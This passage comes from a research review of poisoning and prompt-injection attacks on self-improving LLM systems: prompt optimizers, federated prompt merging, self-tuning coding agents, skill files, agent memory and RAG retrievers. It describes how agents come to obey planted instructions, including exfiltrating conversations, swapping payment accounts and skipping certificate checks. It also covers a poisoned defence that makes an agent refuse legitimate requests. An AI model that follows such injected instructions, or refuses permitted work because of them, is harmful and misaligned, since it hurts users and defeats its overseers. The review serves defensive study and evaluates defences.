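Zhao and colleagues also found a way to influence the optimizer without access to the scoring system. The optimizer receives a batch as one long text in which requests, replies and scores follow each other. An attacker can end a request with text formatted to look like a score. In the experiment, requests likely to produce a harmful reply carried a high fake score and the others a low one. The attacker could identify the likely harmful ones by trying requests on the public assistant beforehand.

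With the same requests, the real helpfulness scores alone had made the assistant safer, with a ΔASR of −0.02. Adding fake scores alongside them raised ΔASR to +0.23. When the researchers combined fake scores with the correctness metric, the highest ASR was 0.56, slightly above the 0.54 they got by controlling the real score. That gap is too small to mean much on 300 requests, but when the developer had picked a vulnerable metric, an attacker who could only write requests did about as much damage as one who controlled the scoring system.

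This is the clearest evidence so far that automated tuning adds an entry point. An engineer who reads a ticket ending in something like a rating would see that the customer wrote it, but the optimizer's model has to work out from the text alone which parts are data and which are feedback. However, many engineers who tune by hand also use a language model, and one who pastes logs into a chatbot and asks for a better prompt would be exposed in much the same way.

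The researchers also counted how often the ASR rose from one step to the next. It rose at 49% of steps without fake scores, 44% with them, and 59% when the researchers corrupted the real score. The +0.23 may therefore come from a jump to a few bad prompts rather than a gradual change.

The run closest to real conditions drew 90% of its requests from a mostly harmless dataset and 10% from HarmBench, and its ΔASR was +0.10. The researchers compare this with the −0.02 of the first run, but the two aren't quite comparable. The first run consisted entirely of harmful requests, which led the optimizer to write a safety rule, and an optimizer that sees one harmful request per batch has less reason to write one. A run with the same mixture and no fake scores would show how much of the +0.10 came from the attack, but the published comparison doesn't include one. A tenth of all training requests is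 also a lot for one attacker to supply to a large organization, though perhaps not to a small one or one that tunes only on failures.

### Marking where each request begins and ends

If the attack works because the optimizer confuses a request with the feedback on it, separating the two more clearly should help. Zhao and colleagues put a marker before and after each request, so that a fake score would clearly be part of the customer's text. This cut ΔASR, the difference between the attacked run and the clean one, from +0.23 to +0.07, and the highest ASR from 30% to 15%.

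The defence uses a few extra tokens and did not reduce quality. The fake scores had lowered the average helpfulness score from 0.61 to 0.57, and the markers brought it back to 0.61. The researchers suggest that a developer could treat an unexplained drop like this as a sign of an attack, although a drop of 0.04 would be easy to miss because prompt optimization is so random.

Any team that tunes its prompts automatically could add such markers today, and probably should. But the experiment used an attacker who didn't know about the markers and didn't try to get around them. The markers also can't help when the genuine score is wrong, since they only identify which text the optimizer should trust as feedback. The researchers suggest using several independent metrics and checking for large differences between them, but left that for later work.

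### One dishonest partner in a shared prompt

Suppose three shops use the same support assistant. They want to improve its prompt together, but they can't show each other their customers' messages. Each shop tunes the prompt on its own tickets and sends only the new wording to a central server. There, a language model merges the three versions into one, which the server sends back to the shops for the next round. This is collaborative prompt optimization, and FedTextGrad does it with TextGrad.

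Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026), in *CPInj*, tested what happens when one client is malicious. Their standard setup had three clients, including the malicious one, and ran for three rounds, with each client taking four tuning steps per round. The attacker could use a language model, knew the original task description and had one example question with its answer, but couldn't see the other clients' data or change the server.

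A planted instruction faces two obstacles in this system. The server's summary may drop it or reword it until it has no effect. If it gets through, the honest clients start the next round with a prompt that gives wrong answers on their own data, and TextGrad tries to repair it. To overcome these obstacles, the attack, also called CPInj, runs TextGrad with the goals reversed. The attacker's optimizer revises the malicious prompt until it causes subtle mistakes, seems likely to survive merging, and reads like an ordinary improvement.

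The researchers tried this on five sets of questions in mathematics, logic and medicine. They compared CPInj with two simpler injections that add text to the end of the malicious client's prompt. CatAttack takes the text from a ready-made collection of distractions, and QueryGCG searches for it by querying the model repeatedly. The results below are for PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

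| Accuracy on PubMedQA (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71 | 72 | 81 |
| CatAttack | 69 | 79 | 74 |
| QueryGCG | 74 | 81 | 50 |
| CPInj | 51 | 17 | 18 |
| CPInj, language model as detector | 62 | 40 | 71 |
| CPInj, DataSentinel | 64 | 43 | 57 |
| CPInj, Attention Tracker | 57 | 39 | 68 |
| CPInj, PromptGuard | 51 | 28 | 74 |
| CPInj, purifying merge (APAgg) | 72 | 47 | 76 |

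CPInj lowered accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and task, by 3 to 63 points and by 22 on average. The attack was strongest on PubMedQA. In one of the milder cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 67% to 64%.

Liao and colleagues also report an ASR, but unlike the one in the HarmBench experiments, theirs is the share of questions the model got right with the untuned prompt and then got wrong under attack. Accuracy is the safer guide here, because some answers become wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack and the ASR can be positive even when the attack has failed. For example, QueryGCG had an ASR of 4% with GPT-4o on PubMedQA even though accuracy went up by three points.

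### What tuning removes and what it leaves

The simpler injections mostly had little effect. CatAttack lowered accuracy by 4 points on average and QueryGCG by about 3, and in 14 of the 30 comparisons accuracy stayed the same or rose. Gemini's accuracy rose from 72% to 81% under one attack, which reflects noise rather than a real improvement, so differences of less than ten points in this study deserve little weight.

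An optimizer's rewriting seems to remove some corruption, but not reliably. QueryGCG still lowered Qwen's score on PubMedQA by 31 points, and CatAttack lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark by 23.

CPInj got past the cleaning because its designers optimized the attack to survive it. It also started from a more damaging instruction than the simpler attacks, which alone might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers gave the simpler attacks the same starting instruction in a test with GPT-4o. On one set of mathematics problems that instruction was enough, and all three attacks cut accuracy from 45% to between 21% and 24%. Adapting to the cleaning mattered on PubMedQA, where accuracy was 72% and 68% under the simpler attacks and 51% under CPInj, and the gap was similar on the logic task.

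PAIR, an older method that refines an attack over repeated attempts, did more damage than CPInj on the competition problems where CPInj was weak, but much less on logic. On the competition problems, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 45%.

The attack did the most damage at an intermediate number of tuning rounds, rather than growing steadily worse as it would if compromise compounded. With GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA, accuracy under attack was 59% after three rounds, 21% after five and 60% after ten, while accuracy without the attack stayed between 75% and 77%. Varying the number of tuning steps within each round also gave the worst result at an intermediate value. Liao and colleagues suggest that repetition first strengthens the planted instruction and that honest tuning later dilutes it. That explanation fits the results, but so does wide variation from run to run. Small changes to the attack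 mattered just as much. When the attacker's optimizer gave all of its goals equal weight, accuracy stayed at 75%, the same as with no attack, but another weighting cut it to 14%.

One malicious client in three is a very large share, and the researchers call it a stress test. They also ran the attack with one malicious client among 15 (6.67%). Accuracy on PubMedQA still fell below the clean level, but by less than in the smaller group. They didn't test a smaller share, and a system with hundreds of clients could behave quite differently.

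How much of this risk comes from automation is also debatable. If three shops wrote a common prompt by hand, a dishonest one could still insert something harmful. But they would probably write shared prompts less often, and a person merging the three drafts would read them. The partners share prompts instead of data to protect privacy, which also prevents them from checking what a proposed change was based on.

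### Detectors and the purifying merge

Liao and colleagues gave the server four existing prompt-injection detectors to examine each client's prompt and remove suspicious ones before the merge. None reliably restored accuracy. The results ranged from almost complete recovery, with Qwen on PubMedQA, to a further loss of accuracy. Gemini's accuracy on the competition problems was 82% without an attack, 44% under attack, and 27% under attack with the detector DataSentinel in place.

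A detector can do harm by removing the wrong prompt. If it flags one of the two honest clients and misses the attacker, the malicious share of the merge rises from a third to a half. The researchers also attribute the weak results to detectors looking at each prompt separately, since a malicious prompt that differs only slightly from the task description doesn't stand out. These detectors were also built to catch instructions hidden in data, but here every client is supposed to send instructions, so finding one isn't suspicious.

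The researchers' own defence, Anchored Purification Aggregation (APAgg), changes how the server merges the clients' prompts. The server first combines them as usual, then revises the shared prompt in several steps, comparing it each time with the original task description. It tries to keep the instructions that help with the task and remove hidden aims and irrelevant behaviour. This reduced the average accuracy loss over the 15 combinations from 22 points to 6. GPT-4o recovered completely on PubMedQA, but Gemini recovered only to 47%, 25 points below its clean score.

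Purifying a prompt can also remove useful advice. On a set of proof-style mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 49% under CatAttack, slightly better than with no attack, but only 17% when the APAgg defence was added. APAgg barely helped against CPInj on the same problems, perhaps because the defence itself caused much of the remaining damage.

An attacker who knows about the defence can prepare for it. Liao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by adding surviving purification to the attacker's goals. Accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 72% to 49%, about the same as with no defence, but on the other four tasks it fell by only one to six points. They describe APAgg as a first step, which seems right, though it is worth having against attackers who haven't studied it.

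Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues describe a much simpler check, rejecting a new prompt when held-out results get worse, although several common optimizers include one. Testing each new prompt on 50 trusted medical questions at the server would have revealed a drop from 72% to 17% immediately. This check would be less useful against the HarmBench attacks, because the corrupted prompts still scored almost normally on helpfulness and the damage appeared only on harmful requests.

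A more selective attack would be harder to catch, but the one Liao and colleagues tested was neither precise nor well hidden. They tried to make GPT-4o answer "unknown" to questions about a particular age group and behave normally otherwise. It answered "unknown" to 26% of the targeted questions, but also to 32% of the questions that were meant to stay unaffected, and overall accuracy fell from 94% to 88%.

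### From one prompt to a whole agent

Both studies tune a single prompt for a single model, with no retriever or tools, so they can't show whether corruption would spread from one part of a pipeline to another as in the shop example. Neither study included a prompt that a person had tuned on the same poisoned data.

The closest newer experiment involves tuning larger systems. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) poisoned the benchmarks of coding agents that improve themselves. Such an agent works through a set of programming tasks, looks at its failures, and then edits its own prompts, tools or code. A benchmark supplies both the requests and the scores, and developers often download one that somebody else made. The attacker in this experiment controls only the benchmark.

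The poisoned tasks asked for short programs that fetch a web page over an encrypted connection. A program normally checks the site's certificate first to confirm that it has reached the real site. The test servers in the poisoned benchmark used certificates that no recognized authority had issued, so only programs that skipped the check could pass. The clean benchmark was identical except that its certificates were valid. Roesner and Kohno then gave each tuned agent ten new tasks involving ordinary public websites, repeated each task three times, and counted the programs that skipped the check.

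After tuning on the poisoned benchmark, two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, skipped the certificate check in 30 out of 30 programs in all five runs, three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two with the open model Qwen3.5-397B. After tuning on the clean benchmark, they skipped it in 0 out of 30 in all four runs. The two benchmarks differ only in the certificates, so the poison, not tuning by itself, must have caused the change. The agents had turned a workaround for the test servers into a general rule. On five further tasks in which the web connection was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates, they still skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 programs.

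The agents' own safeguards did not stop this. SICA's three language-model reviewers examine every change it proposes to make to itself. In the Qwen runs, all three supported making the rule universal, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the model proposing the changes called the rule bad security practice and suggested limiting it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the rule stayed. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark wouldn't have helped either, because they would also have required programs to skip the check.

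The attack failed in other settings. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds of vulnerability and found only this one clearly promising. A third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, instructs itself to propose general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it produced none of the unsafe tools that the attack needs. To continue, the researchers had to rewrite that instruction, which a real attacker couldn't do. After that change, Qwen skipped the check every time, while Sonnet 4.5 built tools that were safe by default and skipped it in none of the 30 programs. Sonnet was safe in this harness but unsafe in two others, so the rules for what an optimizer may change can matter as much as the model.

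A more capable model isn't necessarily safer here. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote an unsafe tool in one of its two poisoned runs but never used it, so its programs stayed safe. Several models were too weak to improve Hyperagents at all, which also kept the agent from learning unsafe behavior this way. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and stronger models may be better at recognizing a bad rule, but they will also be better at learning whatever a benchmark rewards.

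Roesner and Kohno also tested whether further tuning would fix a poisoned agent. After they tuned the Darwin Gödel Machine with the rewritten instruction further on the clean benchmark, it still skipped the certificate check in 28 of 30 programs. SICA skipped it in all 30. A program that never checks certificates still works with valid ones, so the clean benchmark did not penalize the rule. A general security benchmark with one task about certificates reduced the Darwin Gödel Machine's count only to 27. A benchmark that the researchers designed to penalize this particular flaw reduced it to 8, but a developer would have to know about the flaw before building such a benchmark.

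## Experiments on agents that write their own skills and memory

An attacker had to control a benchmark to poison the self-improving coding agents. Other agents learn from their everyday work, so anyone who sends them a request or publishes a web page they read supplies some of the material they learn from.

### From one conversation to a standing rule

Suppose the shop gives its support assistant a skill file on refunds and lets software improve the file. After the assistant handles 40 conversations, a second model, which researchers call the evolver, reads the records of all 40. It looks for steps that recur in successful runs or would have prevented the failures, and writes them into the file. For example, it might add an instruction to ask for an order number before searching. The next morning, the assistant loads the file and follows it with every customer, including those who weren't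 in the original conversations.

Memory works on smaller pieces. After a session the agent saves a note or the raw text, and later it either rereads its latest entries or searches for entries that resemble the new request. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write the update as

$$M_{j+1}=F(M_j,\,C_j)$$

where *M* is the memory at the start of session *j*, *C* is everything that happens in that session, including any web pages the agent reads, and *F* is the process that updates the memory. In a static agent the memory never changes, so an injected instruction loses its effect when the session ends. In a self-evolving agent, *F* can carry the instruction into the next session.

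Text inserted into a trajectory may have no effect. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* lists four later steps that must all succeed: the evolver must write the rule into a skill, the agent must load that skill for the right task, the agent must follow the rule, and following it must have the intended effect. In one failed attack, the evolver wrote the rule into a skill file about answering questions from tables, but the agent then answered such questions without opening any skill.

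### A backdoor planted by an ordinary user

In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve just by sending requests. Their attacker can't see or edit the skill, the trajectories or the evolver, and can't choose which trajectories the evolver reads. The attacker tries to get a conditional rule into the skill. In the paper's example, an agent that maintains a company's invoices learns to replace the payment account whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The agent also makes the edit the user asked for, so nobody notices the replacement until the money is gone.

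In the Trajectory Backdoor Attack (TBA), the attacker's requests include examples of when the extra action is right and when it is wrong. The attacker also asks the agent to work out the rule behind the examples and state it before starting the task, which puts the rule explicitly into the trajectory. The attacker repeats this over many different tasks so that the rule looks like a general lesson.

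Luo and colleagues attacked two skill optimizers, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, on three benchmarks that covered answering questions from search results, answering questions about financial documents, and editing spreadsheets. Each run used 40 trajectories, half of them with the trigger. They then tested the finished skill on 40 new tasks, again half with the trigger, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They replaced the malicious action with a harmless one, which was to add a line with a reference code after the answer or write the code into a particular cell.

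| What the attacker does | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrates the action without explaining it | 6.1% | 18.3% |
| States the rule outright | 20.6% | 46.7% |
| Uses TBA | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Edits the finished skill directly | 51.7% | 51.7% |

(Share of triggered tasks on which the agent gave a correct result and also took the planted action, averaged over three benchmarks. The study gives one figure for direct editing.)

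An attacker who could only send requests did almost as well as one who could edit the file. On Trace2Skill, the difference was one attempt out of 180. Stating the rule directly also worked nearly as well there, so an attacker might not need a clever method.

These rates understate how reliably the agent followed the rule. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent also completes the task correctly, and the model in these runs did so on just 50% to 52% of triggered tasks. It took the planted action on more than 90% of those. The success rate rose to about 70% with GPT-5.5 mostly because that model completed more of the triggered tasks correctly, about 71%. Luo and colleagues instead conclude that stronger models amplify the attack.

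SkillOpt's held-out test did not stop the attack, because the planted action leaves the answer correct. With five triggered trajectories among 40, the attack succeeded 39.4% of the time. The rate was 51.7% with 20 triggered trajectories but only 37.8% with all 40, so clean examples seem to help the attacker, as in *SilentCall*. Five in 40 is an eighth of what the optimizer reads, which is a lot for one customer to supply.

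The tests were small, with each average covering 180 attempts from only nine finished skills. The full attack on SkillOpt succeeded 45.6% of the time in the main comparison and 51.7% in the test that varied the number of triggered trajectories, although the set-up seems to be the same. In the experiment that removed parts of the attack, the full version's success rate is 48.3% in the text but 51.7% in the table. Removing any one part lowered success to between 32% and 38%, so the parts matter whichever figure is right. The harmless stand-in is a more serious limitation, because a model that will add a reference code might refuse to change a payment account.

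Safeguard models, versions of OpenAI's open models built for safety work, gave mixed results. Replacing gpt-oss-20b with its safeguard version cut success from 53.9% to 43.3%, but the same change with gpt-oss-120b raised it from 47.8% to 51.7%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In both cases the safeguard model served as both the agent and the evolver, so the test doesn't show how well it would work as a filter between the trajectories and the skill.

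*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* independently tests TBA on four skill-writing systems and three benchmarks. The success rate averaged 37.6% over the 12 settings, ranging from 0% to 97.3%. This study counts the planted action even when the answer is wrong, so its rates should be higher than the 61% to 67% that Luo and colleagues reported with the same model, Kimi-K2.5, but its average is lower. Several of the 12 averages are close to a third, which suggests that the rule often takes hold almost completely in one of a setting's three runs and hardly at all in the other two.

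The study's own attack, BadEvolve, averaged 79.6% and never fell below 59.3%. It first runs on a copy of the system, finds which of the four steps is failing, and revises the poisoned tasks accordingly. The attacker also sets the reference answers for those tasks, which ordinary users can't usually do.

### Commands from a web page

The attacker in *Zombie Agents* doesn't need an account. Yang and colleagues put instructions on a web page, had an agent read the page during a harmless task, and checked whether the agent stored the instructions and obeyed them later. The instructions were to send every later conversation to an outside address and to copy files off the machine. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash and could search the web, read pages and run commands.

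The simplest kind of memory keeps recent text and drops the oldest, so an ordinary injection disappears once enough new text has arrived. The attacker's instructions included an order to reread the malicious page in every round, which kept them in memory throughout the test of about 20 rounds. Taking the page down would probably end this version of the attack once the last copy had dropped out of memory. For memory that the agent searches, the attacker attached the instructions to sentences on many common topics, so that almost any request would retrieve a copy.

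The experiment with searchable memory strongly favored the attacker. The agent carried out 300 tasks designed to lead it to the malicious content, and about 240 copies of the instructions ended up in a memory of 3,000 entries. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single exposure can be enough, but their only evidence is two case studies that don't report success rates.

When the agent stored its history word for word, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time. The rate fell to about 12% when a model first condensed each session into a reflection, and to between 3% and 15% when it extracted refined lessons. Yang and colleagues say that condensing memory isn't a valid defence. That is fair for an agent that can run commands, but condensing memory reduced the rate much more than their three defensive prompts, which left it above 60%. The planted text was a blunt list of orders unrelated to the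 task, so a summary of what the agent had learned could easily leave it out.

### Lessons that are true in one place and wrong elsewhere

Summarizing has the opposite effect when the poison looks like a lesson. In *OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning), Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten short cases through ordinary conversation. Each case described a task, a way of handling it, and a disaster that would follow from the wrong choice. For example, an agent that reads about a flight booked into a hurricane and a cabin booked before a blizzard concludes that it must check the weather before booking any travel. It later does so for a customer who has to attend an indoor business meeting.

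| Accuracy (%) | No memory | Memory, no attack | Memory, after OEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 82.6 | 91.4 | 40.3 |
| Simple agent with GPT-4o, medical questions | 84.3 | 87.1 | 42.9 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, school mathematics | 96.0 | 98.9 | 28.6 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, medical questions | 91.7 | 93.1 | 69.4 |

The mathematics and medical tests had 350 questions each. On 114 tasks that required software tools, the simple agent's accuracy fell less, from 98% to 87%, but its average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9. An attacker could use these extra steps to increase a company's bills.

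Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of test questions whose answers the attack turns from right to wrong or, for tools, the share of tasks to which it adds steps. With GPT-4o, the ASR was 59% on mathematics, 52% on medicine and 72% on tools. Without the disasters, the mathematics figure was 15%. When the agent consulted the ten cases directly instead of a rule distilled from them, the rates fell to 47%, 34% and 65%. Distilling the cases into a rule made the attack stronger because the rule kept the advice but dropped the circumstances in which it was right.

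The set-up made overgeneralization likely. The reflection instructions told the model to act as a safety analyst reading incident records and to write down the most important principle. The attack had little effect when a small share of the batch was poisoned and was strongest when all of it was. These agents also had no held-out test like SkillOpt's, which should reject any rule that cuts accuracy from 91% to 40%. Such a test would be less likely to reject the weather rule, since the customer still gets a ticket and most metrics don't count one extra lookup.

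Using a model to audit inputs and memories for malicious or illogical content reduced the success rates of four older attacks to below 15%, but OEP still succeeded on 40% of mathematics questions. Having several agents debate each lesson before storing it reduced OEP's success rate further, to 29%.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea further by using only runs that really succeeded. The attacker picks successful runs that share some habit and attaches notes crediting the habit for the success. The evolver then recommends the habit in situations where it does harm. The paper reports an attack success rate of 95.7%, but few outsiders could choose which runs a company's optimizer learns from.

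### A defence that learned to refuse legitimate requests

Self-Evolving Defense (SED) learns from attacks on an agent. A judge model reviews each trajectory, and when it finds harm, another model writes a security policy for the agent to consult in future. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed how to use this against the agent's users. In a simulated Slack workspace, they hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent did so, and SED correctly flagged the harm. But the new policy often restricted adding people to channels in general, when the problem was following such instructions from untrusted text.

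One such episode cut the agent's success on legitimate requests to add or invite people from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. The agent refused at least one legitimate request in each of the ten poisoned runs. Its performance on unrelated tasks did not drop, and the defence still blocked all 60 injection attempts. The success rate was 52% in a second set of ten poisoned runs, compared with 36% in the first, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Further poisoned episodes did not reduce the success rate further.

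The attack works only if the agent follows the original injection. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each resisted all 16 attempts, which left SED with nothing to learn from. This complicates the claim in several of these studies that more capable models are more vulnerable. A more capable model may be more likely to turn a plausible lesson into a working rule, as GPT-5.4 did with OEP's mathematics cases, but it may also be less likely to follow an injected command.

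Five more direct attacks on SED failed. For example, fake logs and receipts meant to show that the agent had done harm did not fool the judge in any of ten cases. SED was vulnerable when it turned a true observation into a general rule. It sometimes made the same mistake without an attacker, when its judge mistook a legitimate action for a harmful one.

Two changes to that step raised the success rate on legitimate tasks, which started at 52%. Showing the policy-writing model a similar but legitimate request as well raised it to 82%. An automatic check that looked for overly broad rules and tried them on made-up legitimate requests raised it to 88%. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent model, the gains were smaller, from 44% to 72% and 60% respectively.

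### How long planted rules last

Luo and colleagues followed their attack with up to five updates on clean data, each with 40 new trajectories. The backdoor's success rate stayed between 42% and 47%. A skill that had already been through several clean updates was about as easy to poison as a new one. In *OEP*, rules like the weather-checking one still affected 72% of tool tasks after 50 ordinary requests. SED's policy also stayed in memory, although the agent's success on legitimate requests recovered to 60–65% with continued normal use.

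Clean trajectories contain no evidence against a backdoor that leaves every answer correct, as Roesner and Kohno found with their coding agents. An overly broad refusal does visible damage, which later learning could correct. But all of these tests were short. Five updates amount to 200 trajectories, which a busy support assistant might produce in a day.

Studies of memory alone agree that planted entries persist across sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes outside content that made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about their users, which the assistants could still use once the content was gone. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the assistant Hermes, which Lin and colleagues also tested, is easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes saves information more freely and loads it into the system prompt at the start of every session. In *MemoryDojo*,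 Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long tasks and found all of them susceptible, but to very different degrees.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports that the obvious remedy, checking entries before saving them, works much less well when the attack goes beyond a plainly corrupt entry, for example when the poison stays dormant until a certain context appears.

### Spread between tasks, users and tools

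Every successful attack on skills in these studies spread to new tasks of the same kind, since the test tasks were never the poisoned ones. The evidence that these attacks spread to other kinds of tasks is weaker. SED's bad policy had no effect on four unrelated Slack tasks, and Luo and colleagues tested each skill only on the benchmark that had produced it. Attacks on memory shared by all tasks are less contained. In *Zombie Agents*, the later requests were unrelated to the one that led the agent to the malicious page.

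An attack's spread between users depends on whether they share what the agent learns. The clearest case is SkillClaw, which collects sessions from many users and sends the improved skills back to all of them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, tested it with PoisonedEvolution, an attack in which one contributor supplies session records that credit a harmful step for a task's success. With three poisoned records in a batch of 30, the harmful step appeared in the new skill in 546 of 600 trials across six evolver models, which write the skills. In tests with one strong evolver, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned record among 30, in 21 with two and in all 25 with three. With three among 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25. The number of poisoned records seems to matter more than their share of the batch, because an evolver may treat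 one odd record as an accident but three as a pattern.

These figures count harmful text in a skill file. The researchers didn't run the skills to see whether other users' agents would follow them, and they turned off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. The result is also hard to reproduce. PoisonedEvolution succeeded in 369 of the 600 original trials on Trace2Skill, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it on the same system, all nine attempts failed. Of their 36 attempts across two attacks and two systems, 24 were rejected, 9 left part of the harmful behaviour in the skill and 3 left all of it. Uploading a malicious skill to a public marketplace is a more direct way to reach many users, and it doesn't need an evolver.

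Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility of a feedback loop. Once other users' agents follow a poisoned skill, their sessions would repeat the harmful step and appear to be independent evidence for it. The experiment stopped after one update, so it didn't test this. The clean updates in the TBA study don't settle the question either, because they contained no further attacks and the success rate did not grow.

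In *Zombie Agents*, the agents read malicious instructions with a tool for fetching web pages and carried them out with a tool for running commands. This could also happen within a single session, but an agent that stores the instructions in memory can run the command on a later day. Someone investigating the command would then find nothing suspicious in the web pages fetched that day.

### Where a static agent would have been safe

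A static agent doesn't learn from its conversations, so neither the backdoor in skills nor OEP would have worked on it. Luo and colleagues' attacker could still have persuaded it to add a reference code to the attacker's own answers, but no other request would have been affected. However, the "no memory" column of the table shows that a static agent would also have scored lower. With GPT-4o, it would have lost 9 points on mathematics and 3 on medicine, but with GPT-5.4 it would have lost only 3 and 1. When the model is already this good at a task, learning from untrusted conversations brings too little benefit to justify the risk.

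*Zombie Agents* is a less clear case. A static agent would forget the malicious page at the end of the session, but it could already have leaked that session's data. In SED, the agent was easier to hijack without learned policies. Without them, it completed all five legitimate tasks but also obeyed the hidden instruction in all six places where Noor and Jiang tried it. With the poisoned defence, it refused legitimate work but kept the outsider out of the channel.

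However, few companies that tune by hand have a static agent, because their engineers apply lessons from one customer's session to later ones. An engineer would probably notice TBA, since its trajectories contain an odd rule, written in plain words and repeated in task after task. OEP and the attack on SED would be harder to catch. After two ruined trips, a travel company might well tell its staff to check the weather before every booking, and after a breach, a security team might well forbid adding anyone to private channels. None of these experiments tested what rules engineers would write from the same trajectories.

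## Experiments on poisoned retrievers and tools

An attack can come through a retriever or tool even in a pipeline that nobody has tuned. The shop's attacker gets a refund if the right ticket reaches the answering model at the right moment, whether a person or an optimizer wrote the prompts. Most experiments on retrievers and tools therefore use untuned pipelines. They measure how vulnerable these parts are before tuning, but don't show whether tuning makes the weaknesses easier to exploit or spreads them further.

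An attacker can corrupt retrieval in three places. One is the collection of documents, to which the attacker adds a ticket or a web page. Another is the retriever's training, which the attacker reaches by slipping bad examples into the training data or by publishing a finished retriever for others to download. The last is the agent's store of solved tasks, which some agents search for examples to imitate. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups planted documents and planted memories together as knowledge poisoning, since both enter before retrieval and can affect many later requests. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.)

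### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

Many retrievers turn each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The retriever scores a document *T* against a question *Q* as

$$S(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big)$$

where the two functions *f* produce the embeddings and Sim measures how close they are. The model then reads the *k* documents with the highest scores, often five.

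Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack. The poisoned document must be among the *k* that the model reads, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These can conflict, because a document that only repeats the question would rank near the top but wouldn't change the answer. Their attack joins two pieces of text, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer. The attacker chooses the question and the answer in advance and needs no access to the model. When the attacker added five such documents per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts, without knowing which retriever the system used, the system gave the chosen answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set.

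The chance of success is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Tuning can change both the chance that a poisoned document is retrieved and its effect on the answer. In the shop example, the rewriter's new prompt made the search likely to return the attacker's ticket for every damage complaint, and a new prompt for the answering model could make it more or less likely to treat the ticket as true.

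### Fewer documents and longer pipelines

Later attacks need only one document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one, CorruptRAG. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) disguises the false answer as news. The planted document presents the true answer as outdated, describes invented events that changed it, and cites several authorities for the new version. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one document) and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO, a set of search queries.

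Those tests were much easier for the attacker than PoisonedRAG's. The Natural Questions collection held at most 127 genuine passages, and the largest of the three collections held 9,139. The four models that answered the questions had 4 to 8 billion parameters. By default, the model that wrote the poisoned documents also judged whether they had worked.

Many real systems also cut documents into chunks before indexing them and use a second model, the reranker, to reorder the results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on this longer pipeline, including PoisonedRAG, their own attack CRCP, and *Joint-GCG* (2025), which adapts the poison to the retriever and the answering model at once.

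| Attack success rate (%) | Retriever and model only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93 | 12–17 |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96 | 27–37 |
| CRCP | 90–96 | 89–96 |

(Ranges over three sets of questions and six models.)

Chunking separates the text that gets a poisoned document retrieved from the text that misleads the model. When Nie and colleagues cut documents into chunks of 128 characters, the highest-scoring chunk of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity score. The CRCP attack makes each chunk misleading on its own and adapts it to a reranker. Without the reranker adaptation, its success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%. Chunking and reranking made this pipeline harder to attack only for attackers who had not prepared for them.

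### What counts as a wrong answer

Some of these success rates look too high. In the short pipeline, PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 88% with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, yet 33% of the replies contained the correct answer. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the replies contained both the correct answer and the attacker's false one. Some of those replies may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it, but they would still count as successful attacks.

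Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, had a small Llama model answer them, and scored the replies in two ways. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies, but a judge model rated only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as unclear.

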